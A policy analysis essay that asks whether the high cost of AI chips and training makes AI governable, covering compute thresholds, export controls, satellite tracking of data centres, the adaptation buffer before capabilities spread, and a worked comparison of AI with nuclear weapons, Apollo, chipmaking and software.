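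Li and Bye (2026) explain in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* how they estimated the number of agents that chips shipped from 2025 to 2027 could run. They converted projected shipments of scarce high-bandwidth memory into an equivalent number of Nvidia GB300 chips, then multiplied by the number of agents each chip could run at once. The result for frontier models as a group was 30–170 million agents, according to Stewart, compared with 1.9 billion for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Because agents can run day and night, the frontier agents would work as many hours as roughly 140–700 million full-time employees. These are upper limits on use, since some of the chips will train models instead, and delays in building data centres could leave others idle for a time.

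Even so, chips may remain scarce. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) finds that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Stewart. If China received 10% of the chips in Li and Bye's estimate, it could run about 190 million DeepSeek agents, or 3–6 million agents using a model as demanding as Claude Fable 5.

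These costs are a barrier to serving millions of people, but much less of one to using a model for a few tasks. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a home computer's graphics card matched frontier performance within a year. In October 2026 it reported a test of GLM 5.3, an open Chinese model, on security fixes that the makers of the Firefox browser had published but not yet sent to users. The model turned the fixes into working attacks on six versions of the browser, for about $1,000 each.

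## Does high capital cost make AI governable?

High capital cost makes it easier for governments to find and supervise the companies that train the newest models, but it gives them much less power over who obtains the same capabilities a year or two later. The argument that cost makes AI governable has three steps, each only partly true: high costs leave only a few actors, those actors depend on large sites and a handful of suppliers, and a government that knows the sites and suppliers can enforce its rules.

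### Why compute is easier to govern than data or algorithms

Sastry and colleagues rated compute, the other ingredients of a model and the finished model itself on their four properties:

| | Detectability | Excludability | Quantifiability | Concentration of suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | High | High | High | High |
| Data | Low | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Algorithms | Low | Low | Medium | Medium |
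| Skilled people | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Trained model | Low | Medium | Low | High |

The ratings are judgements based on how chips differ from trained models. Only one developer can use a chip at a time, and its owner can always disconnect it. But a copy of a trained model needs so few chips that nobody can reliably find every place where the model is running. Sastry and colleagues therefore argue that governments need to regulate how companies develop the most capable models, as well as how people use them.

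They describe three ways a government could use compute. It could learn who is building what, for example by requiring cloud companies to check the identity of large customers, as banks do, and to report very large computing jobs. It could steer development by subsidising some users and denying chips to others. It could enforce rules by cutting off compute to anyone who broke them.

Sastry and colleagues suggest some ways to build enforcement into the hardware. Chips could be designed to exchange data quickly with only a set number of others, which would stop anyone from assembling a large cluster. They could also require a digital licence that a regulator renews, or start a large training run only after several parties had approved it. The researchers call these mechanisms unproven and warn that hackers or an abusive government could exploit a remote off-switch.

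Such rules could leave most computing unaffected. In 2022, AI chips for data centres made up less than 1% of high-end chips and about one in 400,000 of all chips produced.

### Who owns and who uses AI chips

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Ownership is concentrated and becoming more so, as the cost argument predicts.

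Use is less concentrated. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five leading laboratories used in December 2025, expressed as the equivalent number of Nvidia's H100 chips:

| Laboratory | Central estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
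| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

The central estimates for the five laboratories add up to 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (May 2026) puts the total in operation at about 16 million, which would give the laboratories 38%. If new chips take six months to install instead of three, only 12 million were in operation and the laboratories' share was about half. The rest probably went to smaller developers, companies running open-weight models, and other kinds of AI, such as systems that choose posts and advertisements for social media.

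A regulator that watched only the five laboratories would therefore miss at least half of the world's AI computing power. One that dealt with the five largest owners would reach much more of it, including most of what OpenAI and Anthropic use, because both rent nearly all their chips. But as Sastry and colleagues point out, cloud companies have a financial reason to approve customers. Google and Amazon are also helping to finance Anthropic.

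The 29% of computing power outside the five largest owners comes to nearly 6 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI calculates that one million could support dozens of GPT-4-scale training runs at once. Not all of those chips are in suitable clusters, but a rule that covered only the largest owners would leave more than enough capacity to train a model of that size.

The laboratories' share of the world's computing power may rise. OpenAI quadrupled its computing power in both 2024 and 2025, while the world total tripled in 2025. If OpenAI and Anthropic together started with 20% of the total and their share grew by a third each year, they would have about 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. Epoch AI offers this as an illustration, not a forecast, because the two companies would run out of chips to take over from others.

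### Finding data centres from above

Large AI sites are hard to hide. The record for power capacity at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its database of these sites explains how outsiders find them. Analysts start from news reports, company statements and permits, then check satellite images for outdoor cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation, which together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse. They use the number and size of the cooling fans to estimate how much heat the chips give off, and therefore how much power they use. At one Google building in Omaha, the analysts counted seven cooling towers and estimated a capacity of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly the figure in the permit.

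About 80% of the method's estimates of computing power capacity, in megawatts, should fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. But analysts can misread a photograph. They once mistook the condensers on a Microsoft building in Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated its capacity at 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size.

By 3 December 2026, the research group Epoch AI's database covered an estimated 46% of the world's AI computing power, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. Epoch AI works mostly from public information, and a government with spy satellites and legal powers could cover more. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends satellite images as one of several ways to verify future agreements on AI.

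Smaller sites are the main gap. Epoch AI notes that many data centres below 100 megawatts could together hold a significant amount of computing power. A site of that size is big enough for a legally important training run. Suppose a developer performs 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in several American rules, over 90 days on H100 chips working at 25% of their peak speed:

10²⁶ ÷ (10¹⁵ × 25% × 7.8 million seconds) ≈ 51,000 chips

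Each chip and its share of the server would draw about 1.3 kilowatts, for a total of roughly 66 megawatts. A training run at the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ operations would need a tenth as much power. The developer could also divide the work among several sites, though that slows communication between the chips.

A government trying to hide a project would not publish permits or press releases. It could put the chips underground or inside another industrial plant, although Sastry and colleagues knew of no AI supercomputer hidden that way.

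Even a perfect map of data centres would not show what happens inside them. In 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis that xAI had built for its own models. This change of user would not have been visible from above. Epoch AI lists Google DeepMind as the user of the Omaha site but marks this as speculative. A regulator needs information from the owner to learn who is training what, so satellite images can only supplement reporting rules.

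### Export controls

Export controls are the main test of whether a government can deny others compute when there are only a few suppliers. In October 2022 the United States banned sales to Chinese organisations of the chips most useful for AI, and restricted sales of the machines and software for making them. It updated the rules a year later. The controls exempted chips for video games to avoid disrupting ordinary trade.

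Export controls have probably limited the amount of computing power in China. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, uses the company's own chips and has only 7% of the capacity of the world's largest data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. However, Epoch AI estimates that smuggled chips supplied about a third of China's AI computing power at the end of 2025.

The controls have been less effective at keeping capabilities out of China, since the best Chinese open-weight model is only months behind the frontier. A country with fewer chips can still train a strong model, but has more difficulty serving it to hundreds of millions of people or running as many experiments. Chip controls are therefore better at limiting the scale on which a rival can use AI than at denying it a particular capability.

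Export controls also give the target country a reason to develop its own suppliers. Sastry and colleagues report that China retaliated with controls on raw materials for chipmaking, and that some critics thought the United States should have kept China dependent on foreign suppliers for longer. If China builds a complete supply chain, the United States will lose much of its leverage. But China was seeking independence before 2022, so the US controls may have accelerated that effort without causing it.

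### What compute thresholds require

Several laws and orders use the amount of computation in training to decide which models need extra scrutiny. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer of such a model must notify the European Commission, test the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft (Heim and Koessler, *Training Compute Thresholds*, 2024). Fines for breaking the Act can reach 7% of worldwide turnover (Reuters, *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply*, 2025).

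President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, required companies to tell the government about training runs above 10²⁶ operations and share the results of safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was 10²³, because a small specialised model might help someone design a weapon. The AI Diffusion Framework, a later set of American export rules, also used 10²⁶. The Trump administration withdrew the order and the framework in 2025, but California adopted the 10²⁶ threshold in a law that year.

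Renting chips for 10²⁶ operations costs about $225 million, and renting them for 10²⁵ costs a tenth as much. A compute threshold is therefore roughly a spending threshold, and it exempts universities and small companies. But the amount of money needed to reach it falls every year as chips improve.

When the White House announced its threshold, no publicly known model had reached it. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) identifies xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, as the first to do so. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had found 33 models above 10²⁵ and another 22 that it could not rule out. Of the 25 models with a numerical estimate, only Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4 were above 10²⁶.

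| Threshold | Date | Number of models | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ | Mid-2025 | 33 | Epoch AI's count |
| 10²⁵ | End of 2028 | 103–306 | Kumar and Manning's forecast |
| 10²⁶ | Start of 2027 | About 30 (10–80) | Epoch AI's projection |
| 10²⁶ | Start of 2030 | Over 200 | Epoch AI's projection |

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) gives the longer forecast for the EU threshold. Both forecasts imply that a regulator able to examine every covered model in 2025 would need either several times the staff or a higher threshold within a few years.

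Only 12 companies made the 33 models on the mid-2025 list, though. If regulators assess each company's safety practices once instead of starting afresh with each model, their work grows more slowly than the number of models.

### Hooker's critique and the replies

The computer scientist Sara Hooker argued in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that fixed compute thresholds would probably fail, because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changing quickly. Better data and training methods let small models outperform much larger ones. For example, Aya 23, with 8 billion weights, easily beat BLOOM, with 176 billion. A model can also gain abilities after training if it spends longer on each answer, which a count of training operations doesn't include. Hooker added that no government had explained why it chose 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ operations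 as its threshold.

The examples of small models are weaker evidence than they seem, because a model with few weights can still take a lot of compute to train. Training 8 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens takes as many operations as training 80 billion on 1.5 trillion. But later models support Hooker's point. By compute alone, Grok 4 is above the EU threshold and Kimi K2.5 is below it, even though Kimi K2.5 matched Grok 4 with about 1/86 of the computation.

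The Act has a partial remedy. Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* notes that officials can also classify a model by its abilities, using benchmarks and other technical tools. They may also count computation spent on generating training data, which would include some of the computation used in distillation. But this would rarely change a model's classification. For example, generating 100 billion tokens with a teacher model that uses 100 billion weights per token takes about 2 × 10²² operations, or 0.2% of the threshold.

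Heim and Koessler replied to Hooker that a compute threshold should serve only as a first filter. Compute is an imperfect guide to risk, but a developer can estimate it before training starts and a cloud company can check it. Tests of a model's abilities are more informative, but they can't be run until the model exists. Regulators should therefore use the threshold to choose which models to examine and the tests to decide what the developer has to do.

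*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) makes a similar distinction. Restricting how companies release a model needs careful cost-benefit analysis, whereas requiring them to register it has little downside, even if some registered models prove harmless. Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, which is also critical of thresholds, largely agrees. It accepts them as a way to get a few large companies to talk to the government, but not as a basis for expensive obligations.

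Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* defends compute thresholds by arguing that the leading language models have consistently been those trained with the most compute, so new dangers should appear in those models first. That is no longer always true, since GPT-5 scored higher than Grok 4 with probably about an eighth of the training compute. But GPT-5 was still well above the EU's threshold, which only has to cover the leading models, not rank them.

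Much of the disagreement comes from asking one number to do two jobs. A regulator who wants to watch the frontier has to raise the threshold as training runs grow, by about fourfold a year on Heim and Koessler's figures. A regulator who wants to catch every model with a particular dangerous ability has to lower it as methods improve, by about threefold a year on the central estimate. Starting from 10²⁵ operations in 2023, the two thresholds soon separate:

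| Year | Threshold that follows the frontier | Threshold that follows a fixed ability |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10²⁵ | 10²⁵ |
| 2024 | 4 × 10²⁵ | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| 2025 | 1.6 × 10²⁶ | 1.1 × 10²⁴ |
| 2026 | 6.4 × 10²⁶ | 3.7 × 10²³ |

By 2026 they differ by a factor of about 1,700. A run at the lower threshold costs less than $1 million, so a rule based on it would cover a great many developers. Hooker instead proposes a threshold that adjusts automatically to cover a fixed percentage of each year's models. This would do the first job well but not the second, because models with older abilities would fall out of scope as they became cheap to train. Hooker also recommends combining compute with other measures in an index of risk, which might catch some of those models.

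A threshold can't do much to control modified copies either. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that fine-tuning, a short additional round of training, typically takes less than 1% of the original computation. Sastry and colleagues describe researchers who removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 Chat with one graphics chip and $200.

### The European Union's outdated threshold

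Companies in a concentrated industry can be easy to find but still hard to regulate. The European Commission has known for years which companies train the largest models, and it can change the AI Act's 10²⁵ FLOP threshold without new legislation, but whether to do so has become a political dispute.

Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that France and Germany pressed for a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. Some experts, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, also favoured a revision, and a way for developers to argue that their model should not count. Raising the threshold to 10²⁶ would have removed both of the French company Mistral's models on Epoch AI's 2025 list and almost all the others with a numerical estimate.

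Bertuzzi reported in April 2026 that the Commission had still not committed to updating the threshold (*AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*). Enforcement was due to begin in August, and tens of models were about to cross the threshold. The delay could be innocent, since companies also want stable rules. But if changing one number takes this long, regulation will struggle to keep up with costs and capabilities that change several-fold a year.

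High capital cost may make disputes over AI regulation harder to settle. Governments want data centres and successful local companies, so a firm with tens of billions of dollars to invest has bargaining power. It can also afford lawyers and specialists, while Hooker describes a severe shortage of technical staff in government. Sastry and colleagues warn that if governments gain more control over compute, powerful companies may try to use that control to their own advantage.

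### How long is the adaptation buffer?

High costs may delay the spread of an AI capability long enough for governments to prepare, even if they can't stop it. In a 2025 essay, *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner called this delay an "adaptation buffer". It starts when a capability first appears, at a price only a few developers can pay, and ends when it is widely available. Toner argued that societies should use the time to strengthen their defences, because trying to prevent the spread would be less realistic and require much more intrusive control.

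If followers have to train their own models, a simple formula gives the buffer's length:

buffer in years ≈ log(cost of the first model ÷ follower's budget) ÷ log(yearly fall in cost)

Suppose a dangerous capability first appears in a model that cost $500 million to train, the same as Grok 4. Each rate below combines a 1.3-fold yearly gain from chips with a low, central or higher estimate of the gain from better methods.

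| Yearly fall in training cost | Time until $50 million is enough | Time until $5 million is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 2.6-fold | 2.4 years | 4.8 years |
| 3.9-fold | 1.7 years | 3.4 years |
| 11.7-fold | 11 months | 1.9 years |

At the central rate, spending ten times as much on the first model lengthens the buffer by only 1.7 years.

Open-weight models currently end the buffer much sooner, since they trail the frontier by 3 to 10 months, which is shorter than any period in the table. Decisions to publish weights therefore now limit the buffer more than the cost of training does. The buffer could lengthen to a year or more if the leading open developers stopped publishing, but it would end at once if someone stole a new model's weights and released them.

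Wide availability also comes in stages, because a model that anyone can download may still be expensive to use. At the average rate of decline, 13-fold a year, an attack that costs $1,000 in computing when it first becomes possible would cost about $77 one year later. Well-funded criminals might use it in the first year, and many more people in the second.

Governments may not be able to use the whole buffer before open models catch up, because a developer can discover a capability months before it tells anyone. Suppose a developer finds that its new model can break into well-defended networks, releases the model two months later, and an open model catches up six months after that. Outsiders have six months to prepare if they learn of the capability at release, and eight if the developer has to report it immediately. A compute threshold can help give them this notice even if it can't contain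 the capability, because the first developer to reach the capability will usually be far above the threshold.

Sastry and colleagues also suggest using compute that governments can control to defend against attacks that use compute outside their control. During the buffer, defenders could get early access to the newest model and enough chips to search widely used software for flaws before attackers have the same tools. Six months may be enough for a browser maker to fix a flaw and send out the update, but it is too short for a hospital to replace equipment whose manufacturer no longer updates the software.

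## Does AI code as a concentrated technology or a diffusing one?

AI looks like a concentrated technology when the question is who trains the best model first, and like a diffusing one when it is who can get the same capability a year or two later. Some writers compare AI to nuclear weapons and others to electricity, but their forecasts conflict less than their analogies do because they are often answering different questions.

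### The case for concentration

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known forecast of concentration in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any intellectual work a person can, to be "more like nukes than the internet". He predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the US government would have some form of national project to build it. The leading laboratories would merge, more or less voluntarily, and Congress would spend trillions of dollars on chips and power.

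Cost plays a small part in Aschenbrenner's argument. He expects AI to make the whole American arsenal obsolete, and concludes that AI will have to come under a military chain of command. He doubts that regulation could keep up when the situation changes every week. He also thinks that only a government could protect the weights from Chinese spies, and that without this protection superintelligence (AI much smarter than people) would spread to dozens of rogue states. He therefore agrees that a model is cheap to copy, but forecasts concentration because he expects the state to make copying difficult.

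Aschenbrenner discusses cost mainly in a footnote, where he predicts that secret algorithms and clusters costing hundreds of billions of dollars will leave two or three leading developers, with open models a couple of years behind. The prediction about open models has not held so far, since they are only 3 to 10 months behind. In a tally posted under *How did Leo do*, a review of Aschenbrenner's predictions, a reader marked the prediction that open models would fade as wrong and the prediction of a government project as undecided. The laboratories were still private companies in late 2026, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public.

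It may be hard to tell whether Aschenbrenner's main forecast has come true. Dubach, in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, describes it as a call for nationalisation, but Aschenbrenner wrote that the project might look more like the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing. He doesn't appear to have changed his mind about the speed of AI progress. He now runs a hedge fund based on his predictions, and a friend told Fortune (2025) that he was backing his views with money. The fund also gives him a financial interest in being believed.

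Epoch AI estimates that combining the laboratories' computing power in one organisation would bring larger training runs forward by about a year, even without much other help from the government.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) also compares AI with nuclear weapons, but it opposes an American Manhattan Project for superintelligence. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then chief executive of the data company Scale AI. They think it implausible that a laboratory could keep its secrets from a superpower, so they do not expect one country to keep a monopoly. According to Fortune (2025), they warn that such a project could backfire, and propose deterrence, transparency and international cooperation instead. Under their version of deterrence, a state that tried to dominate others through AI could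 expect them to sabotage its project.

Hendrycks and colleagues aim their non-proliferation policy at terrorists and other rogue actors. Governments would track AI chips much as they track enriched uranium, and developers would guard their models' weights, because nobody can recall a model after its release. The policy treats chips as a concentrated technology and weights as a diffusing one. Tracking chips could stop a rogue group from building a large cluster. It would do much less against a group that needs only one rented server, and an open model has already produced working attacks on a web browser for about $1,000.

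### The case for diffusion

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding classes AI with general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and computers, which many industries can use. His 2024 book, *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, examines past industrial revolutions through case studies and statistics (GovAI, *Book Talk*, 2024). He told Kevin Wang that the countries that came out ahead had spread general-purpose technologies across their whole economies, but had not necessarily monopolised the newest inventions (Wang, *Jeffrey Ding on the Diffusion of AI Technology*, 2025).

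Ding applied this idea to China in testimony to the US Senate, *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI* (2023). He split the indicators in a widely used index of national innovation into two groups, those for inventing new technology and those for spreading it, and averaged each country's world rankings:

| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Inventing new technology | 13.8 | 11.9 |
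| Spreading it through the economy | 47.2 | 26.9 |

China came close to the United States at inventing technology but was far behind at spreading its use. In 2018, for instance, more than 85% of American firms used cloud computing, over twice the Chinese rate.

Ding limited his claim to long-run economic growth. He accepted that who invents something first may matter more for military power or control of supply chains, which are Aschenbrenner's main concerns. He also cited an article he had written with Helen Toner and Jenny Xiao, in which they judged that Chinese language models were years behind foreign ones. That judgment is now out of date, since the best Chinese open model is about three months behind the best closed model on sale. But Chinese developers can catch up at making models while Chinese businesses remain slow to adopt them. Ding still emphasizes adoption. In an early 2026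 interview with the *South China Morning Post*, which Climateer Investing's *China vs. USA* (2026) reposted in part, he described the contest as a "diffusion marathon" that would take decades.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a similar argument about adoption in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They cite a survey in which 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but their use took up only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. American factories took nearly 40 years to benefit much from electricity, because their owners first had to redesign buildings and jobs around it.

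Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that governments can't enforce non-proliferation of AI. Their 2026 essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, explains that nuclear controls were at least somewhat enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium. They see no equivalent physical bottleneck in AI and note that a hostile state can match the frontier within months. Their argument is too strong for training and large-scale use, which both need scarce chips, but it is much closer to the truth for running an open model on a single server.

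Their argument concerns two kinds of diffusion, economic adoption and misuse. Slow adoption limits how quickly AI changes the economy, but they point out that an attacker can use a model to cause harm without first reorganising a company. A forecast of slow economic change is therefore no reason to expect misuse to spread slowly.

*An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable*, a reply to Aschenbrenner, asks which hard step the United States could stop China from reproducing. Georgetown Law's *Diffuse and Democratize* raises the same issue from a policy perspective. If progress is fast and copying is easy, extra computing power gives at best a temporary advantage. If bottlenecks persist, whoever controls the chips and data centres has lasting power over everyone else. It therefore makes sense to score the cost of copying separately.

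### How many others followed

A small exercise, using scores invented for illustration, shows how much the separate score matters. It compares AI with four earlier technologies on two attributes, each scored from 0 (very cheap) to 1 (very expensive). The outcome is the number of independent producers ten years later.

| Case | First-copy cost | Copying cost | Producers after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
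| Manhattan Project | 0.9 | 0.9 | 3 |
| Apollo | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1 |
| Leading-edge chip fabrication | 0.7 | 0.9 | 3 |
| Software | 0.1 | 0.0 | 1,000 |

The nuclear count is correct. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949 and Britain in 1952, so three countries had the weapon by 1955. France followed in 1960 and China in 1964. Israel, India, South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea later brought the total to ten, though South Africa dismantled its weapons. Calling the British and Soviet programs "independent" is generous, since British scientists had worked at Los Alamos and Soviet spies had obtained the American plutonium design. But the Soviet Union still had to build its own reactors and plants, so there is good reason to give nuclear weapons a high copying cost.

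Apollo's count is also correct if it covers only landings with people on board. The United States made six between 1969 and 1972, and no other country has made one. The Soviet Union tried to build a Moon rocket, but all four test launches failed. If robotic landings were included, the count would have reached two countries within the decade.

Three companies compete at today's leading edge in chipmaking, but six eventually made chips of the 14-nanometre class, which was new in 2014. Six is the more consistent figure to compare with the nuclear count, which also measures a fixed capability.

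The software figure is only a round number, since no single piece of software defines the category. Counting the companies that wrote their own word processor would also give a very different figure from counting the people who copied one.

### The calculation

The exercise treats each pair of scores as a point on a graph, and gives more weight to the cases nearest to AI:

d² = (difference in first-copy cost)² + (difference in copying cost)²

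weight = e^(−d² ÷ 2h²)

The number h sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. At h = 0.3, a case 0.3 away gets a weight of 0.61, one 0.6 away gets 0.14, and one 0.9 away gets 0.01. The forecast is a weighted average of the base-10 logarithms of the outcomes, which are 0 for one producer, 0.477 for three and 3 for a thousand. Without logarithms, the software case, with its thousand producers, would dominate the average.

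AI's score depends on whether it is treated as frontier training or as released weights. Frontier training scores (0.7, 0.8), because another company would have to pay for its own cluster and training run. Released weights score (0.7, 0.1), because the first developer has already paid for the training and others only have to download the file and find a server.

| Case | d² from frontier training | Weight | d² from released weights | Weight |
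|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | 0.05 | 0.757 | 0.68 | 0.023 |
| Apollo | 0.08 | 0.641 | 0.85 | 0.009 |
| Chip fabrication | 0.01 | 0.946 | 0.64 | 0.029 |
| Software | 1.00 | 0.004 | 0.37 | 0.128 |
| Total | | 2.35 | | 0.19 |

For frontier training, the forecast is:

(0.757 × 0.477 + 0.641 × 0 + 0.946 × 0.477 + 0.004 × 3) ÷ 2.35 ≈ 0.35

10^0.35 ≈ 2 producers

For released weights, it is:

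(0.023 × 0.477 + 0.009 × 0 + 0.029 × 0.477 + 0.128 × 3) ÷ 0.188 ≈ 2.17

10^2.17 ≈ 150 producers

The first-copy cost is the same in both cases, so the whole difference comes from the copying score. A forecaster who measured capital intensity by first-copy cost alone would predict about three producers in both cases and miss this difference.

### What changes the forecasts

The forecast for frontier training hardly moves when the inputs change, but the forecast for released weights moves a great deal:

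| Change | Frontier training | Released weights |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.2 | 148 |
| h = 0.2 | 2.4 | 730 |
| h = 0.5 | 2.8 | 26 |
| AI's first-copy cost is 0.9 instead of 0.7 | 2.1 | 15 |
| Six chip manufacturers instead of three | 3.0 | 164 |
| 100 software producers instead of 1,000 | 2.2 | 31 |
| Software left out | 2.2 | 2.6 |

Raising the copying score for released weights from 0.1 to 0.3 cuts the forecast from about 150 producers to nine, and raising it to 0.5 cuts the forecast to three. Most of the fall therefore comes while copying is still fairly easy. Real barriers may not follow the same curve, because the scores are invented and the formula produces the curve.

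The forecast of two producers is stable but not necessarily accurate. It is already too low if a producer is any company able to train a model with more than 10²⁵ operations, about half of GPT-4's total. Twelve companies had done so by mid-2025, little more than two years after GPT-4's release. The forecast makes more sense as an estimate of how many companies will share the frontier as it advances, but even there Epoch AI currently tracks five leading laboratories.

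The figure of 150 has a different problem, which is that it depends on who counts as a producer. The four cases count producers, but most organisations with a copy of an open model did not produce it. Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the binary* reports that Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, hosts more than 200,000 text-generation models, many of them modified versions of a few originals. The figure is far too low if everyone who adapts a model counts as a producer, but it may be too high if only those who train a comparable model from scratch count.

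### Three codes instead of one

Forecasters can avoid this confusion by separately scoring how hard a capability is to achieve for the first time, how hard it is for others to obtain later, and how hard it is to use on a large scale.

| Code | What to measure | Recent value | Closest cases in the exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| First achievement | Yearly compute budget of a leading laboratory | $50 billion for OpenAI in 2026 | Manhattan Project, chip fabrication |
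| Later replication | Months until an open model matches the best closed one | 3–10 months | Software |
| Large-scale use | Hardware cost of running a million agents at once | About $1.2 billion for Amazon's Ergo | Chip fabrication |

The cost of first achievement can be measured by a laboratory's compute budget, which covers experiments and failures as well as the final training run. That budget should be compared with the number of laboratories within, say, three months of the best model. If budgets keep rising and the number stays at five, high cost is not concentrating the frontier any further.

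The lag of open models behind the frontier shows how long a capability takes to become available to anyone with suitable hardware. But the lag depends on decisions to publish, so forecasters should also record what a second developer would have to pay to train an equivalent model. On the central estimates, that cost falls about 3.9-fold a year. Estimates of the lag also need frequent updating. In 2024 Epoch AI put it at 5 to 22 months, according to the Centre for Future Generations, and a forecast based on that range would now overstate how much time governments have.

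The cost per million agents shows who could afford to use a capability on a large scale, even if the weights were free. Large-scale use also depends on who owns the chips, and five companies held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Neither figure measures demand, so economic forecasts also need a measure of adoption, such as the share of working hours in which people use AI.

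Concentrated supply does not always give sellers much power over their customers. *Competition in Generative AI* (Egan, Russel and colleagues, 2026) analyzes card payments by 174 million American consumers. About 2.9% of them paid for a major AI service in April 2026, and the main providers kept only 20% to 45% of their customers from one year to the next. Customers were sensitive to price and increasingly saw the services as substitutes. A few companies can own most of the chips and still compete hard on price. That helps consumers, but a government that wants to restrict a service would still have only a few companies to deal with.

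The three codes also make the published positions easier to compare. Aschenbrenner mostly forecasts first achievement. Hendrycks and colleagues want to limit large-scale use by taking advantage of the scarcity of chips, and to slow replication by protecting weights. Ding writes about large-scale use, and Narayanan and Kapoor's argument against non-proliferation is about replication. Their remaining disagreement is largely about policy. Aschenbrenner thinks a determined state could keep the best weights secret, while Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that anyone could keep them from a superpower.

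### Are four cases too few?

Four cases are too few for a real forecast. A more serious problem is that in every case, the first copy and later copies were either both expensive or both cheap, so the cases can't show which cost limited the number of producers. No case resembles AI with released weights, so the forecast for released weights depends on assuming that both costs matter equally.

The total weight is 2.35 for frontier training but only 0.19 for released model weights, less than a fifth of what one perfectly matching case would supply. The formula divides by this total, so it produces a definite answer however weak the evidence is. A low total is a sign that the reference class is missing, so forecasts made with this method should include the total weight.

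The remedy is to look for cases with expensive first copies and cheap later ones. New medicines are a good candidate. A company spends heavily to develop and test a drug. Rivals could often then make the same chemical cheaply, but patents keep them out for years. If a case like this scored (0.7, 0.2) and had ten producers after ten years, adding it would cut the forecast for released weights from about 150 to 16. That one relevant case would count for more than the other four together. Medicines also suggest a third attribute to score, which is how well the law or secrecy prevents copying when the cost doesn't.

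### Does splitting the code let a forecaster choose the result?

Having separate codes for first achievement and replication could let forecasters pick the one that supports the prediction they want. They could use the first to predict tight control or the second to predict rapid spread. A single score would hide this choice without removing it, because forecasters would still have to decide whether "AI" means a training run or the file it produces.

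The best protection is to write down the question before choosing the code. The question should name the actor, the capability, the scale and the date, which usually settles the matter:

- "How many companies will have a model within three months of the best one in 2030?" is about first achievement.
- "How many criminal groups will be able to get a model in 2028 that hacks as well as the best model of 2026?" is about replication.
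- "Could a country under export controls run ten million agents at once in 2028?" is mainly about large-scale use. At Ergo's cost, it would need about $12 billion of hardware, and a way to obtain the chips.

To automate much of its economy with AI, a country would need both a good enough model and enough chips to run it widely, so a forecaster should estimate when each will be available and use the later date. A small group planning a cyberattack could do without large-scale use.

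Forecasters should also choose the cases, set the value of h and define each score in advance. Ideally, two people would score the technologies without seeing each other's answers, and a third would do the calculation, as the administrator did in Green and Armstrong's experiment. If the two sets of scores gave forecasts of 9 and 150 producers, the forecasters should report that whole range.
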